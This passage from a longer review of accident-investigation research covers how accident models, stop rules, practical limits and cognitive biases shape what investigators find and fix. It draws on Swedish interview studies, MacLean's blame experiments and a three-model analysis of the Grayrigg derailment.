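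A manual contains an accident model, which determines which factors count as important. Investigators look for those factors, so the causes they find reflect the model. This is the principle "what you look for is what you find". Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel added a second principle, "what you find is what you fix", because the causes typically became specific problems for the organisation to solve. If both principles hold, a factor left out of the manual is also left out of the remedial actions.

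The omission can carry over into later work. HERA results went into a database meant to support risk assessments of future air traffic systems. Since the analysts had classified every event by its human errors, anyone who consulted the database would find plenty of evidence that human error was the main risk. The numbers might be accurate, but nobody could use them to test the premise behind the classification.

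"What you find is what you fix" is an appealing ideal, since there is little point in finding causes and leaving them alone. But the manuals give weak guidance on remedial actions, so it is doubtful that organisations reliably achieve it. The project's interviews with investigators confirmed that other considerations also affect which remedies they choose.

Later writers have used the first principle more loosely. The Chemical Engineer's *The Imperfections of Accident Analysis* explains it through assumptions about possible causes, much as Hollnagel did. IChemE's version is wider and covers the many factors that may constrain an investigation. This wider version is probably true, but it combines the influence of the accident model with the practical limits that Rasmussen described.

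### Matching the method to the system

If every method favours some causes, investigators need a reason to choose one over another. In their 2008 survey for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, Hollnagel and Speziali began with 21 methods and sorted nine of them by the kind of system each could explain. They adapted two scales from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that accidents are inevitable in some complex technologies.

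**Coupling** describes how strongly the parts of a system depend on each other. A tightly coupled system has little slack, and trouble in one part spreads quickly. **Tractability** describes how easy the system is to describe. A post office is tractable because people know how it works and it does not change while being described. A hospital emergency department is intractable because its work changes too fast for a complete description.

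| Kind of system | Example | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Loosely coupled, tractable | An assembly line | AEB, HERA, root cause analysis, HINT (root cause analysis of minor human errors) |
| Tightly coupled, tractable | A single subsystem of a nuclear plant | Swiss cheese, MTO, CREAM (a network of actions and working conditions) |
| Loosely coupled, intractable | A university | None |
| Tightly coupled, intractable | A whole nuclear plant | STAMP, FRAM |

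Hollnagel himself developed FRAM, the Functional Resonance Accident Model. Investigators using it describe what each function in the system needs and produces, and how its performance normally varies. They then look for how ordinary variations could have combined to cause the accident, so they do not need to find an error or a root cause.

Hollnagel and Speziali thought root cause analysis suited some accidents and FRAM suited others, and did not call any method the best. Root cause analysis requires a system that is tractable enough for investigators to trace causes backwards, and loosely coupled enough for them to be confident that removing the root cause will prevent another accident. Hollnagel and Speziali also expected methods to become outdated as systems changed, and estimated that methods typically lag behind technology by 20 years or more.

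They suggested six questions to help investigators choose. Three concern tractability: whether anything similar had happened before, whether the organisation had procedures ready, and whether it quickly brought the situation under control. The other three concern coupling: whether the accident stayed within one subsystem, whether its consequences were familiar, and whether they were in proportion to the event that started it.

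For the bottling plant overflow, the answer to all six questions would probably be "yes". Floats have jammed before, the spill was over in minutes, it involved one tank, and hot fluid burns people. The answers point to a simple method such as root cause analysis, which would probably lead investigators to the float. But most of the questions are about how the accident unfolded and what harm it did. An accident can stay within one tank even though the decisions behind it involved the whole company, and a simple method would make investigators less likely to discover those decisions.

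Hollnagel and Speziali acknowledged that investigators must answer the questions from an initial, informal understanding of the accident, but thought an experienced investigator should manage this without premature assumptions about the cause. This is hard to reconcile with their view, in the same report, that nobody can begin an investigation with a completely open mind.

In its foreword, the inspectorate accepted that a nuclear plant as a whole calls for FRAM or STAMP, but judged that most of the incidents the industry investigates are simpler, so MTO or CREAM is suitable. It added that MTO may even be too time-consuming for minor events. This judgement may well be right, but the Swedish industry had been using MTO since the 1990s, so its incidents may have looked simpler partly because investigators had described them one factor at a time.

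Researchers also disagree about how to classify accident models. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, discussed FRAM under the linear chain-of-events model, together with the domino and Swiss cheese models, and treated her own model, STAMP, separately. Hollnagel helped to classify the eight manuals and had a rival model of his own, so the label "complex linear" is not neutral. A different judge would probably reach the same finding about the manuals, though, since Leveson also counts the Swiss cheese model as linear.

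### What a study of manuals cannot show

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel could learn from the manuals what organisations told their investigators to do, but they would have needed to observe investigations or read the resulting reports to learn what investigators did. An experienced investigator may ignore the manual, or fill in its diagram after reaching a conclusion by other means. Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson (2022), in *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)*, note that everyday pressures affect how people apply even advanced methods.

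All eight manuals had the same kind of model, so the study had no systemic manuals to compare them with. Even if every investigator had followed the manuals exactly and found exactly the causes they described, this would not show whether a different manual would have led them to find different causes.

Accident reports provide some evidence of what investigators look for in practice. In *Learning from accident investigations*, Cedergren and Petersen (2010) examined all the railway accident reports that the national investigation boards of Sweden, Norway and Denmark issued in 2008 and 2009. They sorted the causes into three levels: micro (technical faults and human actions), meso (organisational actions and the physical environment) and macro (regulation and relations between organisations). In all three countries, most of the causes were at the micro level, and about half of all recommendations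 concerned human factors.

These results suggest that a broad approach in a manual does not guarantee broad findings. They do not prove it, because the boards may not have used manuals like the eight in the study. Counting causes also favours the micro level, because nearly all railway accidents involve a technical fault or a human action, but not all involve a failure of regulation. However, the variety of causes differed between the three countries, which is harder to explain by the nature of railway accidents alone.

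### Does an accident model dictate the findings or direct the search?

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel wrote that causes "reflect" the assumptions of the investigators' model. Hollnagel and Speziali wrote that assumptions or methods "direct" investigators towards some things more than others, as did Cedergren and Petersen. These claims are milder than the literal meaning of "what you look for is what you find", which is that investigators find only what their model contains.

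There is a serious case that an investigation method dictates what investigators find. Hollnagel and Speziali say the results of root cause analysis are limited to the categories the method defines, and the two columns of an AEB chart are at least as restrictive. Even a surprising fact may not correct this, because investigators can reinterpret it. Reiman and Rollenhagen observed that major accidents have proved safety models wrong, but only until somebody explained the accident in hindsight as fitting the existing model. EZ-pdh's *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis Help*, a training firm's copy of an investigation manual, warns that a ready-made hypothesis can lead users to discard or ignore information that does not fit it.

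The best evidence that models direct findings without completely dictating them comes from the history of the methods. According to Hollnagel and Speziali, people usually develop a new method after a major accident that the existing ones cannot explain. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led them to add human factors to methods that had dealt mainly with technology, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led them to add organisational factors. If models completely dictated findings, nobody would have noticed that the old methods were inadequate. But the methods changed only after two of the worst accidents in the history of nuclear power, which suggests that established models strongly influence what investigators find.

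Some manuals also allow for unexpected findings. Under the framework of the AIBN, Norway's accident investigation board, the facts must "drive the analysis process", and investigators may return to an earlier phase when they discover something new. This lets them change their minds, but a model still influences their work because they have to decide which facts to collect.

Both readings may be right about different stages of the work. A form with fixed categories can nearly dictate what investigators record but only direct what they notice. An investigator using the AEB chart may know that the company cut its maintenance budget, and may tell colleagues. If the official analysis has no place for the budget, a reader at head office will not learn about the cut, and for preventing another accident, that is much the same as if nobody had noticed.

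An investigator using a method without categories still relies on their own assumptions, which are harder to inspect. FRAM, for example, has no list of causes, and Hollnagel and Speziali say that its users therefore need extensive experience of the industry and of human and organisational factors. Categories also make analyses more consistent and less dependent on who carries them out.

It is safer to use more than one set of assumptions. Sklet's *Methods for accident investigation* recommends that teams from several disciplines investigate major accidents, supported by suitable formal methods, each of which has its own area of application. An organisation could also add a category to its manual for causes that fit nowhere else, and count how often investigators use it. Regular use would be evidence that investigators can notice causes the model leaves out. An empty category would be harder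 to interpret, since it could mean either that the model was complete or that nobody had looked beyond it.

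## What investigators say limits their inquiries

Investigators can follow a good manual only if they have the time, access and authority. After comparing the eight manuals, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel therefore interviewed Swedish investigators about how they analysed accidents and chose remedial actions, and published the study in 2010. The investigators believed they followed the ideal of "what you find is what you fix", but their descriptions of their own work often contradicted it.

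### Interviews with 22 investigators

Six of the 22 investigators worked in health care and four on road accidents. Three each came from rail, shipping, nuclear power and the Swedish Work Environment Authority. Lundberg and colleagues say they chose such different fields to see which problems the fields shared. They held most of the in-depth interviews in 2007, then transcribed, compared and grouped the answers. With three to six people per field, the study could show that a problem existed but not how common it was.

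Some constraints limited what investigators could learn about an accident. Hutchinson, in *What you find is not always what you fix*, a summary that shares the study's title, lists them:

- Investigators needed experience and knowledge of the task to understand what had happened.
- They sometimes lacked resources, and many were short of time.
- They had difficulty speaking to everyone involved, particularly people outside their own company.
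- Managers did not always welcome criticism, which made it harder to examine their part in an accident.

Most of these constraints resemble the organisational conditions that modern accident models treat as causes. At the bottling plant, an investigator with two other cases to finish and no access to head office would be in much the same position as the operator with two machines to watch. The researchers were surprised that people who used such models to explain accidents had seldom applied them to investigations.

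### Where the interviewees stopped

The interviewees also described their stop rules. According to The Human Diver's *Stop Rules* (2026), a blog post by a company that trains divers in safety, the most common answer was that they stopped when they could devise a remedy. Hutchinson reports several other answers. Some investigators stopped when they had ticked off all the facts or described the chain of events. Others stopped when they had covered the factors three steps back from the event, or had about five remedies.

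At the bottling plant, an investigator who traces the overflow back three steps reaches the jammed float but does not ask why nobody had tested it. An investigator who wants five remedies can propose a clean float, a monthly test, an automatic cut-off, a different type of alarm and a second operator without mentioning the maintenance budget.

The most common answer is nearly identical to Rasmussen's rule that a search ends when a cure is available. Neither the quota of three steps nor that of five remedies depends on the accident, so both support his broader claim that investigators stop for practical reasons, though neither is among his rules. The answers also suggest that investigators can be aware of stop rules they leave unstated in their reports, since these investigators could describe theirs when asked.

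Investigators' accounts are some of the most direct evidence for practical stop rules, but they depend on what investigators remembered and chose to tell. Nobody changed a deadline or an investigator's authority to see whether the investigation would stop at a different point.

### How they chose remedial actions

Interviewees described several influences on their choice of remedies besides the importance of the causes they found. They preferred measures that were tested, measurable and easy to understand, and they often relied on rules. They sometimes directed a recommendation at their own organisation because that was easier than changing another one. Some said cost played no part, while others took it into account or proposed a cheap measure until a better one became available.

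Some investigations also ended by recommending changes that the organisation was already considering. In such cases, the investigator may start with the remedy and then report the cause that justifies it. For example, a plant manager who has wanted an automatic cut-off for years will readily accept a report that attributes an overflow to the lack of one.

A proven remedy is often the sensible choice. A monthly float test will probably prevent more burns than an ambitious, untried reorganisation. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel suggested that choosing a reasonable measure within the limits of the situation might be pragmatically rational, but they worried that investigators would avoid more complicated solutions that might work better. A familiar remedy can also have side effects, and interviewees from nuclear power and shipping said that investigators did not systematically consider the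 new risks a change might create.

No interviewee named poor investigation methods as a constraint. This is weak evidence that the methods were good, because investigators will notice a witness who refuses to talk but may not notice questions their method doesn't prompt them to ask. The researchers thought that better methods would leave most of the other constraints in place, which is plausible, because better methods don't give investigators more time or access to directors.

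In 2010, Lundberg and colleagues found an example of such a question in nine focus groups with 32 participants. On some intercity trains near Stockholm, late passengers could open the unlocked doors and jump aboard as the train moved off. Staff seldom reported this, even though people had died, because it happened every day. In an ordinary investigation, investigators could find the European rule that kept the doors unlocked, but they would be less likely to ask why there weren't more accidents.

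Drivers slowed down when they saw somebody jump, and conductors pulled people into the train or off it. Both precautions required enough staff with enough time to pay attention. A railway that learned only about the doors could therefore cut its staff without knowing it was removing a safeguard. The researchers worked from a short account in a focus group, not a full investigation, and presented their analysis as a sketch.

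### A survey of 108 investigators

In *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues (2010) analysed questionnaire answers from 108 Swedish investigators in health care, transport, nuclear power and the rescue services. The questions covered training, methods, resources, beliefs about causes and the time spent on each phase of an investigation.

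The respondents felt rather short of staff. The phase in which they proposed remedies was comparatively brief and generally poorly supported, which matches the weak guidance on remedies in the eight manuals. They also made too little use of existing risk analyses and audits, which can help investigators find remote causes without interviewing anyone senior. At the bottling plant, for instance, an old audit might show that the float tests stopped soon after the company cut the maintenance crew.

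A staff shortage can also prevent an investigation from starting. In an article published by HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, Sweden's accident investigation authority said that a lack of resources had kept it from regularly opening investigations in health care.

Most respondents thought their investigations were free from pressure to follow a specific direction, although the interviewees described managers who disliked criticism. These accounts can both be true, because an investigator who has a week to finish and knows how managers reacted to the last criticism may ignore the budget without being told to. That investigator might honestly report that nobody had applied any pressure.

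Most respondents also believed that upper management had a relatively strong influence on safety. If that belief is typical, at least some investigators probably leave managers out of their reports because of practical obstacles rather than because their accident model has no place for managers.

Respondents differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as the dominant cause of accidents, but they may have meant different things by the term. In ten interviews with Swedish road, shipping and rail investigators, researchers identified eight meanings of it.

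### Resistance to recommendations

A recommendation can fail even if the analysis behind it is thorough. In a 2012 follow-up, Lundberg and colleagues used the earlier interviews, along with three from air traffic control, to study how investigators got their proposals accepted. They identified four kinds of resistance and 18 strategies for dealing with them. The researchers pieced the strategies together from what people said about their work; no investigator had listed them.

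| Resistance | Strategies found | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient lacks money | 7 | Put a price on each proposal; offer proposals at different prices; leave out expensive ones |
| The recipient gives safety a low priority | 5 | Make fewer or weaker proposals; approach somebody else who can help; point out that the press can read the report |
| The recipient does not meet minimum safety rules | 2 | Rely on the recipient's goodwill where nobody can check; suggest improvements beyond the minimum |
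| The recipient wants good reasons | 4 | Explain the proposal carefully; discuss it with the recipient; know the right people |

Some of these strategies change what the report contains. In one case, investigators thought a 30 km/h speed limit was justified throughout a built-up area, but they proposed it only for a shorter stretch of road because they expected drivers to reject it. A reader who saw only that proposal would underestimate how much of the road the investigators considered dangerous.

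Investigators disagreed about whether to include a proposal they expected to be too expensive. Some left it out. Others included it, and one thought the recipient might give in if the same proposal kept appearing in different investigations. At the bottling plant, a request to restore the maintenance crew would probably be rejected the first time. But if a tank later overflowed at another of the company's plants, somebody at head office could find the earlier request and see the connection, which would be harder if the investigator had left the request out.

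Lundberg and colleagues warned that a balanced investigation can become lopsided when certain kinds of remedy are never adopted. Factors that nobody investigates or corrects are also less likely to appear in accident statistics. Each omission may be reasonable, since there is little point in arguing for a measure that nobody will adopt, but together the omissions can lead an industry to believe that its accidents have only causes that are inexpensive to fix.

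The researchers interviewed only investigators, and suggested that future studies also question the people who receive recommendations. A manager might see a sound objection to a bad proposal where an investigator reports "resistance". The interviews also don't measure how often each strategy worked.

### Checking the accounts against accident reports

People can usually say whether they had enough time, but find it much harder to describe an assumption they have never questioned. They may also be more willing to blame a small budget than their own judgement. Interviews and questionnaires therefore reveal practical limits better than they reveal the influence of an accident model. The two Swedish studies agree, but they share several researchers, so they are not fully independent.

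Cedergren and Petersen, who counted the causes in Scandinavian railway reports, also interviewed two people at each of the three investigation boards. All six complained of a shortage of resources. No board had more than four dedicated railway investigators, and the interviewees said this sometimes made it difficult to finish a report within the intended 12 months.

The three boards reported similar mixtures of causes, although two consistently used a formal method and the third used "no specific method". Technical faults, physical processes and the actions of staff accounted for 78% of the causes reported by the third board, compared with 72% and 68% at the other two. Regulation and relations between organisations accounted for 3% to 5% at all three. If methods strongly directed the search, the third board's mixture should have been different.

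The number of causes varied much more between boards. The median report from the board without a formal method contained 6 statements of cause, compared with 33 and 78 at the other two. A formal method may therefore help investigators record more causes without changing the proportions. But the boards also differed in staffing, tradition and report length, and three boards are too few to separate these influences.

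Cedergren and Petersen attributed the similar proportions partly to the investigators' backgrounds. Most had technical or operational experience, such as driving trains, doing maintenance or managing traffic, and tended to concentrate on what they knew. The Swedish interviewees similarly said their findings depended on what they could understand. If this explanation is right, an investigator's career may influence the findings more than the manual does. But the boards had few investigators with other backgrounds, so nobody could test whether a psychologist or a former regulator would have found different causes in the same accidents.

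Some of the Swedish results may not apply elsewhere. Investigators could warn a reluctant recipient about the press because the public had access to their reports, a threat that would not work in a confidential company inquiry. Shortages of time and awkward relations with powerful people are probably more widespread. The Human Diver describes a construction company whose client often pressed it to deliver, which led to errors and accidents. The client never appeared in the incident reports. This is a single anecdote, but the company had the same reason as many of the Swedish investigators to end an inquiry before it reached somebody it could not control.

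### Workshops on "investigative blind spots"

LFV, Sweden's state-owned air navigation provider, wanted to improve its own investigations. Woltjer, Lundberg and Josefsson (2020), in *Identifying 'Investigative Blind Spots'*, describe a workshop method that they developed with the company. By blind spots they mean organisational factors that affect investigations and that the organisation is unable to see and address. The method has four steps:

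1. In a five-hour workshop, investigators learn about blind spots and brainstorm about what affects their work. They then discuss a set of cards, 16 in the latest version, each with a heading and some examples of a known problem.
2. As homework over the following week or weeks, they spend a few hours rating the cards by how urgently the organisation should act. For the top-rated cards they write down real examples and possible solutions.
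3. In a second five-hour workshop, they revise the cards, choose the most important problems and propose specific improvements.
4. At a closing seminar, they discuss the results with managers and other staff responsible for safety.

Four of the cards correspond fairly closely to Rasmussen's account of why searches end.

| Card | Closest of Rasmussen's rules | A possible result at the bottling plant |
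|---|---|---|
| Focusing on what one can find facts or information about | Information is missing | The team examines the float but not what the operator believed about the alarm |
| Focusing on what one understands oneself | A familiar, abnormal event seems a reasonable explanation | An engineer on the team settles on the jammed float |
| Focusing on what is easy to understand and one knows will work | A cure is available | The team recommends a monthly float test |
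| Moving from analysis to recommendations: the stop rule | Usually, a cure is available | The team stops asking why once it has something to recommend |

The second match is the loosest, because an engineer may understand a fault without having seen it before. The cards do not independently confirm Rasmussen's theory, because their developers drew on earlier research as well as previous workshops, and Lundberg's group knew Rasmussen's work. However, participants brainstorm before they see the cards, so they can name problems the researchers had not expected. Without that step, they could easily name only the blind spots printed on the cards.

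Other cards go beyond the three rules. Two concern recommendations that are uncomfortable for personal or organisational reasons, a problem similar to Leveson's point that people may settle on a politically acceptable cause. Several deal with fragmentation, such as divided responsibility for technology and the difficulty of influencing international aviation rules. An LFV investigator might trace an incident to an international rule but be unable to reach anyone who could change it.

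The workshops need a trusting atmosphere because participants have to admit what they leave out of their investigations. They also depend on managers to act on the results. If investigators say they are too busy to look beyond the control room, only someone who controls their workload can help.

LFV had used the method three times by 2020, with some years between rounds. Participants said they appreciated the chance to reflect on their work, and the company's safety managers were interested in the results and the proposed improvements. These reactions are evidence that people found the method useful, but Woltjer and colleagues' article does not compare investigations from before and after the workshops, so it does not show whether people investigated differently afterwards. LFV could test this by having people who do not know the dates of its reports count the causes outside the control room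 and the recommendations addressed to managers. It would also have to check whether managers carried out those recommendations, because finding more causes would do little for safety if the remedies met the same resistance as before.

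## Experiments on how investigators judge causes

Investigators may not know whether an old complaint about the operator affected their conclusions. Experimenters can test for such effects by giving people accounts of the same accident that differ in one detail and comparing the causes they name.

### A bad safety record

In *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, a psychology dissertation at the University of Victoria in Canada, MacLean (2010) studied how investigators' prior knowledge of people and equipment affects an investigation. Of the 153 Canadian workplace investigators who answered her survey question about such knowledge, 70% said they typically knew the people involved in an accident, and 76% said they typically knew the equipment. In the full sample of 169, 86% thought the best investigator would have at least some knowledge of this kind.

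She then ran an experiment with 153 students.

1. Each student read two safety files, one on a worker and one on a truck tyre. Some students read that the worker had a bad record, and the rest that the tyre did. The other file was neutral.
2. The students read a few facts about a made-up accident and wrote an explanation that blamed whichever had the bad record.
3. Some of them saw slides about tunnel vision, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's first idea. The others saw optical illusions.
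4. All of them read a one-page account of a different accident, illustrated with a photograph from the bad file. A worker was filling a truck tyre with air when it exploded and injured a bystander.
5. They divided 100% of the blame among the worker, the tyre and other factors.
6. They read two more pieces of evidence, one mainly against the worker and one mainly against the tyre, which had seemed about equally strong in a pilot test. Then they divided the blame again.

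At first, students who had read about an unsafe worker gave him 61% of the blame and the tyre 27%. Those who had read about an unsafe tyre gave the worker 36% and the tyre 55%.

MacLean regarded any effect of the files as bias, because they contained nothing about this explosion. That is debatable, since a record of earlier incidents is at least weak evidence. The writing exercise also makes the result harder to interpret, because the students had just practised blaming the worker or the tyre, which real investigators with background knowledge may never have done.

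The extra evidence did little to make the students doubt their original explanations. They tended to rate both pieces as slightly supporting those explanations, whomever or whatever they had blamed. At the bottling plant, an investigator who remembered that the night operator had once been disciplined might similarly blame her absence from the tank on carelessness, while a colleague who remembered trouble with the floats might conclude that she had trusted an alarm that should have worked.

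A safety file is a much narrower influence than an accident model because it creates an expectation about only one worker or one tyre, not accidents in general. If reading a page can change how people divide the blame a few minutes later, assumptions learned over a career may well do so too, but this experiment did not test their effect.

### Training and fact-checking

The slides defined tunnel vision, gave examples and encouraged students to consider other explanations. They made no clear difference to how students first divided the blame. Among students with the unsafe-worker file, those who had seen only the optical illusions still blamed the worker much more than the tyre after the extra evidence, while those who had seen the training slides blamed the two about equally.

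The training backfired with the unsafe-tyre file. Untrained students blamed the worker and the tyre about equally, but trained students blamed the worker more. MacLean suggested that trained students had corrected for the file's influence, which they knew about, but not for the fundamental attribution error, the general tendency to explain people's actions by their character and overlook their situation. The tyre file would have offset this tendency, so correcting only for the file left them blaming the worker more. This explanation fits the results, but MacLean could not measure the general tendency on its own because every student had read an unfavourable file about something.

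She repeated the experiment with 39 professional investigators. Untrained professionals with the unsafe-worker file blamed the worker much more than the tyre, while trained professionals showed no significant difference between the two with either file. Trained professionals also assigned 33% of the cause to other factors, compared with 19% for untrained ones. Training therefore reduced the effect of the file, but only six trained professionals had the unsafe-worker file, so the finding needs testing with more people.

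The training did not clearly help anyone think of more explanations. Trained students suggested an average of 1.9 possible causes, and untrained students 1.8. Trained professionals averaged 3.5 and untrained professionals 2.6, but that difference could easily be due to chance in a sample of 24. However, trained people in both experiments said they needed more information before reaching a conclusion. The training may have worked mainly by making people less willing to stop investigating.

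In a later experiment, reported in *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, MacLean and Schael tested a simpler precaution, which was to separate facts from opinions before judging causes. They gave professionals and students biasing background information and a witness statement that mixed possible facts with opinions. Some participants sorted the statement before judging the likely causes, and others afterwards. Those who sorted it first mistook fewer opinions for facts, but their judgements about causes were no different. An investigator may correctly label "he was always careless" as an opinion and still be influenced by it.

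All these participants worked alone. For teams, Alliance Manchester Business School's *Managing psychological blind spots* recommends appointing a devil's advocate and holding "second-chance" meetings to revisit earlier judgements. A devil's advocate might suggest the alternatives that trained individuals did not think of.

### Professionals and the tendency to blame the worker

MacLean and Dror (2023), in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, gave professionals and students an accident summary written to implicate a worker and a tyre equally. They combined the results with those of two earlier studies that had used the same summary. Both groups preferred to blame the worker. The effect size was 0.97 standard deviations for professionals and 0.32 for the comparison group. The professionals were nevertheless confident in their conclusions and believed they were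 objective.

Professionals can show a larger effect than students without assigning more blame to workers. In the experiments for MacLean's dissertation, professionals gave the worker an average share of 45%, compared with the students' 51%. The gap between worker and tyre was still wider for professionals because they gave the tyre only 30%, compared with the students' 40%, and left more for other factors.

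Professionals may also have had a reason to lean towards blaming the worker when the evidence was evenly balanced. MacLean cites an estimate in the safety literature that human error directly causes 70% of incidents. But she points out that such figures probably come from investigators' own reports, so a tendency to blame workers may have helped produce the statistic that seems to justify it. The HERA database of air traffic errors has the same problem.

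The professionals in her experiment also could not trace the causes very far. When she tried out the materials on eight investigators, some named supervision, management and training. She then told the 39 in the main experiment to consider only direct causes, such as a worker's action or a faulty tyre. This gave everyone the same stop rule and made their answers easier to compare. But the rule also partly explains the worker's large share, and she acknowledged that participants had no opportunity to say what had influenced his behaviour.

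Police research gives another reason to doubt that experience protects against bias. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, officers from criminal investigation offices gave an innocent suspect higher guilt ratings than less specialised officers did. The study was not designed to test this difference, so the finding is tentative and needs further testing.

### The same mistake with a worse outcome

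Near misses and fatal accidents can have identical causes. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) tested whether people judge them the same way. They recruited 212 people through social media: 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety. Each participant read about three invented hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation into each. The researchers kept the events and findings the same but varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died.

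On a five-point scale, the average rating of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when there was a death. The average rating of how important it was to investigate rose from 4.09 to 4.73. Participants could also choose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive. The table gives the number of people in each group who chose a punitive recommendation.

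| Group | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (100 people) | 25 | 27 | 34 |
| Healthcare staff (71) | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Patient-safety experts (41) | 6 | 5 | 10 |

The outcome influenced experts too, although their increase amounts to only four or five people. Expertise affected the responsibility ratings more than the outcome did. A death raised the ratings by about a quarter of a point, while experts rated responsibility 0.6 to 1 point lower than the staff and the public did.

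Lea and colleagues' experts were therefore less inclined than other people to hold individuals responsible, whereas MacLean and Dror's professionals showed a stronger preference for blaming the worker. The kind of expertise may explain the difference. Patient-safety specialists often learn to look for weaknesses in the system, and these participants had a list of contributing factors in front of them. That would fit the idea that an accident model affects judgement, but people were not randomly assigned to professions, and those who dislike blaming individuals may be more likely to take up patient safety.

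Ratings of importance also affect where a search stops. If the hot fluid had missed the worker at the bottling plant, the float would have been just as jammed and the maintenance crew just as small. But the company might have left the incident to the unit's own staff, who would probably have cleaned the float and gone back to work. Wood and Allford's table guards against this by also taking account of what could have happened.

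### A court, engineers and psychologists

Three patients died during dialysis at a hospital. A court found only the chief nurse guilty and gave her a conditional prison sentence, and the hospital removed her from her job. Svenson, Lekberg and Johansson asked engineers and psychologists who was responsible, and published the results in 1999 in *On perspective, expertise and differences in accident analyses*. Both groups attributed the accident mainly to parties other than the nurse.

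Rasmussen's theory predicts this difference, since a court looks for a person who made an error and had control over it. However, the court and the experts differed in both purpose and training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

Analysts also examined the deaths using AEB's two-column chart of human and technical errors. Those with an engineering background tended to find more human than technical errors. This fits poorly with the view that investigators concentrate on what they know best, which Cedergren and Petersen used to explain the causes in Scandinavian railway reports. An engineer may see that a machine worked as its designers intended and conclude that the people around it made mistakes.

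When several analysts apply the same method to the same facts, any disagreement must come from something other than the method. Svenson and colleagues found that analysts' training or motivation affected how many acceptable remedies they proposed, but had less effect on how they described the course of the accident. Ladkin's two student graphs likewise shared most causal links but stopped at different points. A shared method may therefore standardise analysts' accounts of an accident more than it standardises their choices about where to stop or what to change.

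Agreement would not prove the analysts right, because they could all miss whatever the method leaves out.

### A checklist of causes

The most direct experimental test of "what you look for is what you find" compares people given the same evidence but different forms. In *An illusion of objectivity in workplace investigation* (2019), professionals and students first read a file describing an unsafe worker, unsafe equipment or neither. They then explored a database of evidence about a simulated accident. Some recorded its causes on a common type of checklist of "substandard" actions and conditions, and the others used an open-ended form.

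People who used the checklist identified the causes less accurately and attributed more of the accident to the worker. Professionals with the checklist also looked at fewer pieces of evidence than those with the open-ended form. Neither form removed the effect of the safety files.

This experiment provides the comparison that the study of eight manuals lacked, and shows that a different form can lead people to identify different causes. The professionals' shorter search also suggests that a list of categories affects what investigators examine as well as what they write down. Ticking a box may make people feel they have finished, and some of the Swedish interviewees did stop once they had ticked off all the facts.

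The researchers had invented the accident, so they knew its causes and could measure accuracy, which is impossible with a real accident. But they tested only one kind of checklist. A list with questions about staffing, budgets and the equipment manufacturer might lead people to evidence they would otherwise ignore.

### What simulated accidents leave out

Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005), in *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*, objected that earlier research on bias was too unlike real investigations, in which people must decide what information to gather. They therefore developed simulated investigations and used them in three studies.

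In the tyre experiment, MacLean asked participants what further information they wanted, but they could answer only in percentages for the worker, the tyre and other factors. The safety files did not measurably change the students' answers, even though they changed whom or what the students blamed. The files therefore seem to have influenced how students interpreted the accident more than what they looked for. MacLean thought a more sensitive test, with many pieces of evidence to choose from, might give a clearer answer.

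A one-page summary contains little evidence, which could make bias look either larger or smaller than it is in practice. Bias could look larger because the summary has few facts that might overturn an explanation. An investigator quoted in the dissertation described this happening in real cases when "one little fact comes up." But an experiment could also miss some bias, because a real investigator who suspects the operator may never interview the mechanic who could supply that fact.

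Experiments also tend to leave out work pressure. The tyre experiment took students about 50 minutes, and Lea and colleagues set no time limit. *Closing investigations*, a study of patient-safety inquiries, describes heavy workloads and a reliance on the competence and style of a small number of investigators. Occupational Health & Safety's *Cognitive Bias in OHS Investigation* (2024) warns that time pressure and tiredness make people depend more on easily available details that may be irrelevant, such as who supplied the information. Biases might therefore be stronger among investigators with heavy caseloads than in these experiments.

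The experiments also had no commissioning body. One investigator quoted by MacLean said that "superiors may want a certain outcome based upon their own prejudices". Participants had no superior to satisfy and no recipient who might refuse to pay for a remedy, so they had no reason to weaken a proposal in advance, as the Swedish investigators did with the speed limit.

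## The same accident investigated or analysed more than once

Researchers comparing accident models on a real accident usually reanalyse a published report. Separate investigations of one accident are much rarer, but a patient's death in a Swedish hospital in 2010 led to three.

### Three models applied to a train derailment

On 23 February 2007, an express train derailed at a set of points near Grayrigg in north-west England, killing one passenger and seriously injuring 30 people. Points have movable rails that steer trains from one track to another, and steel bars keep those rails the right distance apart. At Grayrigg, the bars and their bolted joints had failed one after another, until a rail moved out of place and the leading wheels climbed off the track.

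A local track manager should have inspected the points five days earlier. Because staff were scarce and access to the track was restricted, he had offered to combine the routine check with an inspection of his own. He then forgot to inspect the points. Nobody noticed at the next day's review meeting, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete.

Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed the derailment with three models:

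- The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) adapted its model from the Swiss cheese model and has used it since 2002. Analysts sort events and conditions into five levels: the accident itself, individual actions, local conditions, risk controls and organisational influences.
- In AcciMap, which Rasmussen devised, analysts place decisions, actions and their consequences on six levels, from national government down to equipment, and join them with arrows.
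- In STAMP, Leveson's model, analysts work out who was supposed to control the danger and what instructions and feedback each of them had.

| Model | Prominent causes | What the analysis left open | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATSB | The missed inspection, reused bolts and nuts, many weak risk controls, the rail company's approach to maintenance | Why the organisational and regulatory problems existed | About half as long as STAMP |
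| AcciMap | The missed inspection, reused bolts and nuts, rules restricting access to the track, the company's decisions on risk and maintenance | The part played by national government | About half as long as STAMP |
| STAMP | The missed inspection, no training on the correct setting for one of the gaps between the rails, signalling that could not detect the failure, the company's management | Whether years of reorganisation had raised the risk | About twice as long as either of the others |

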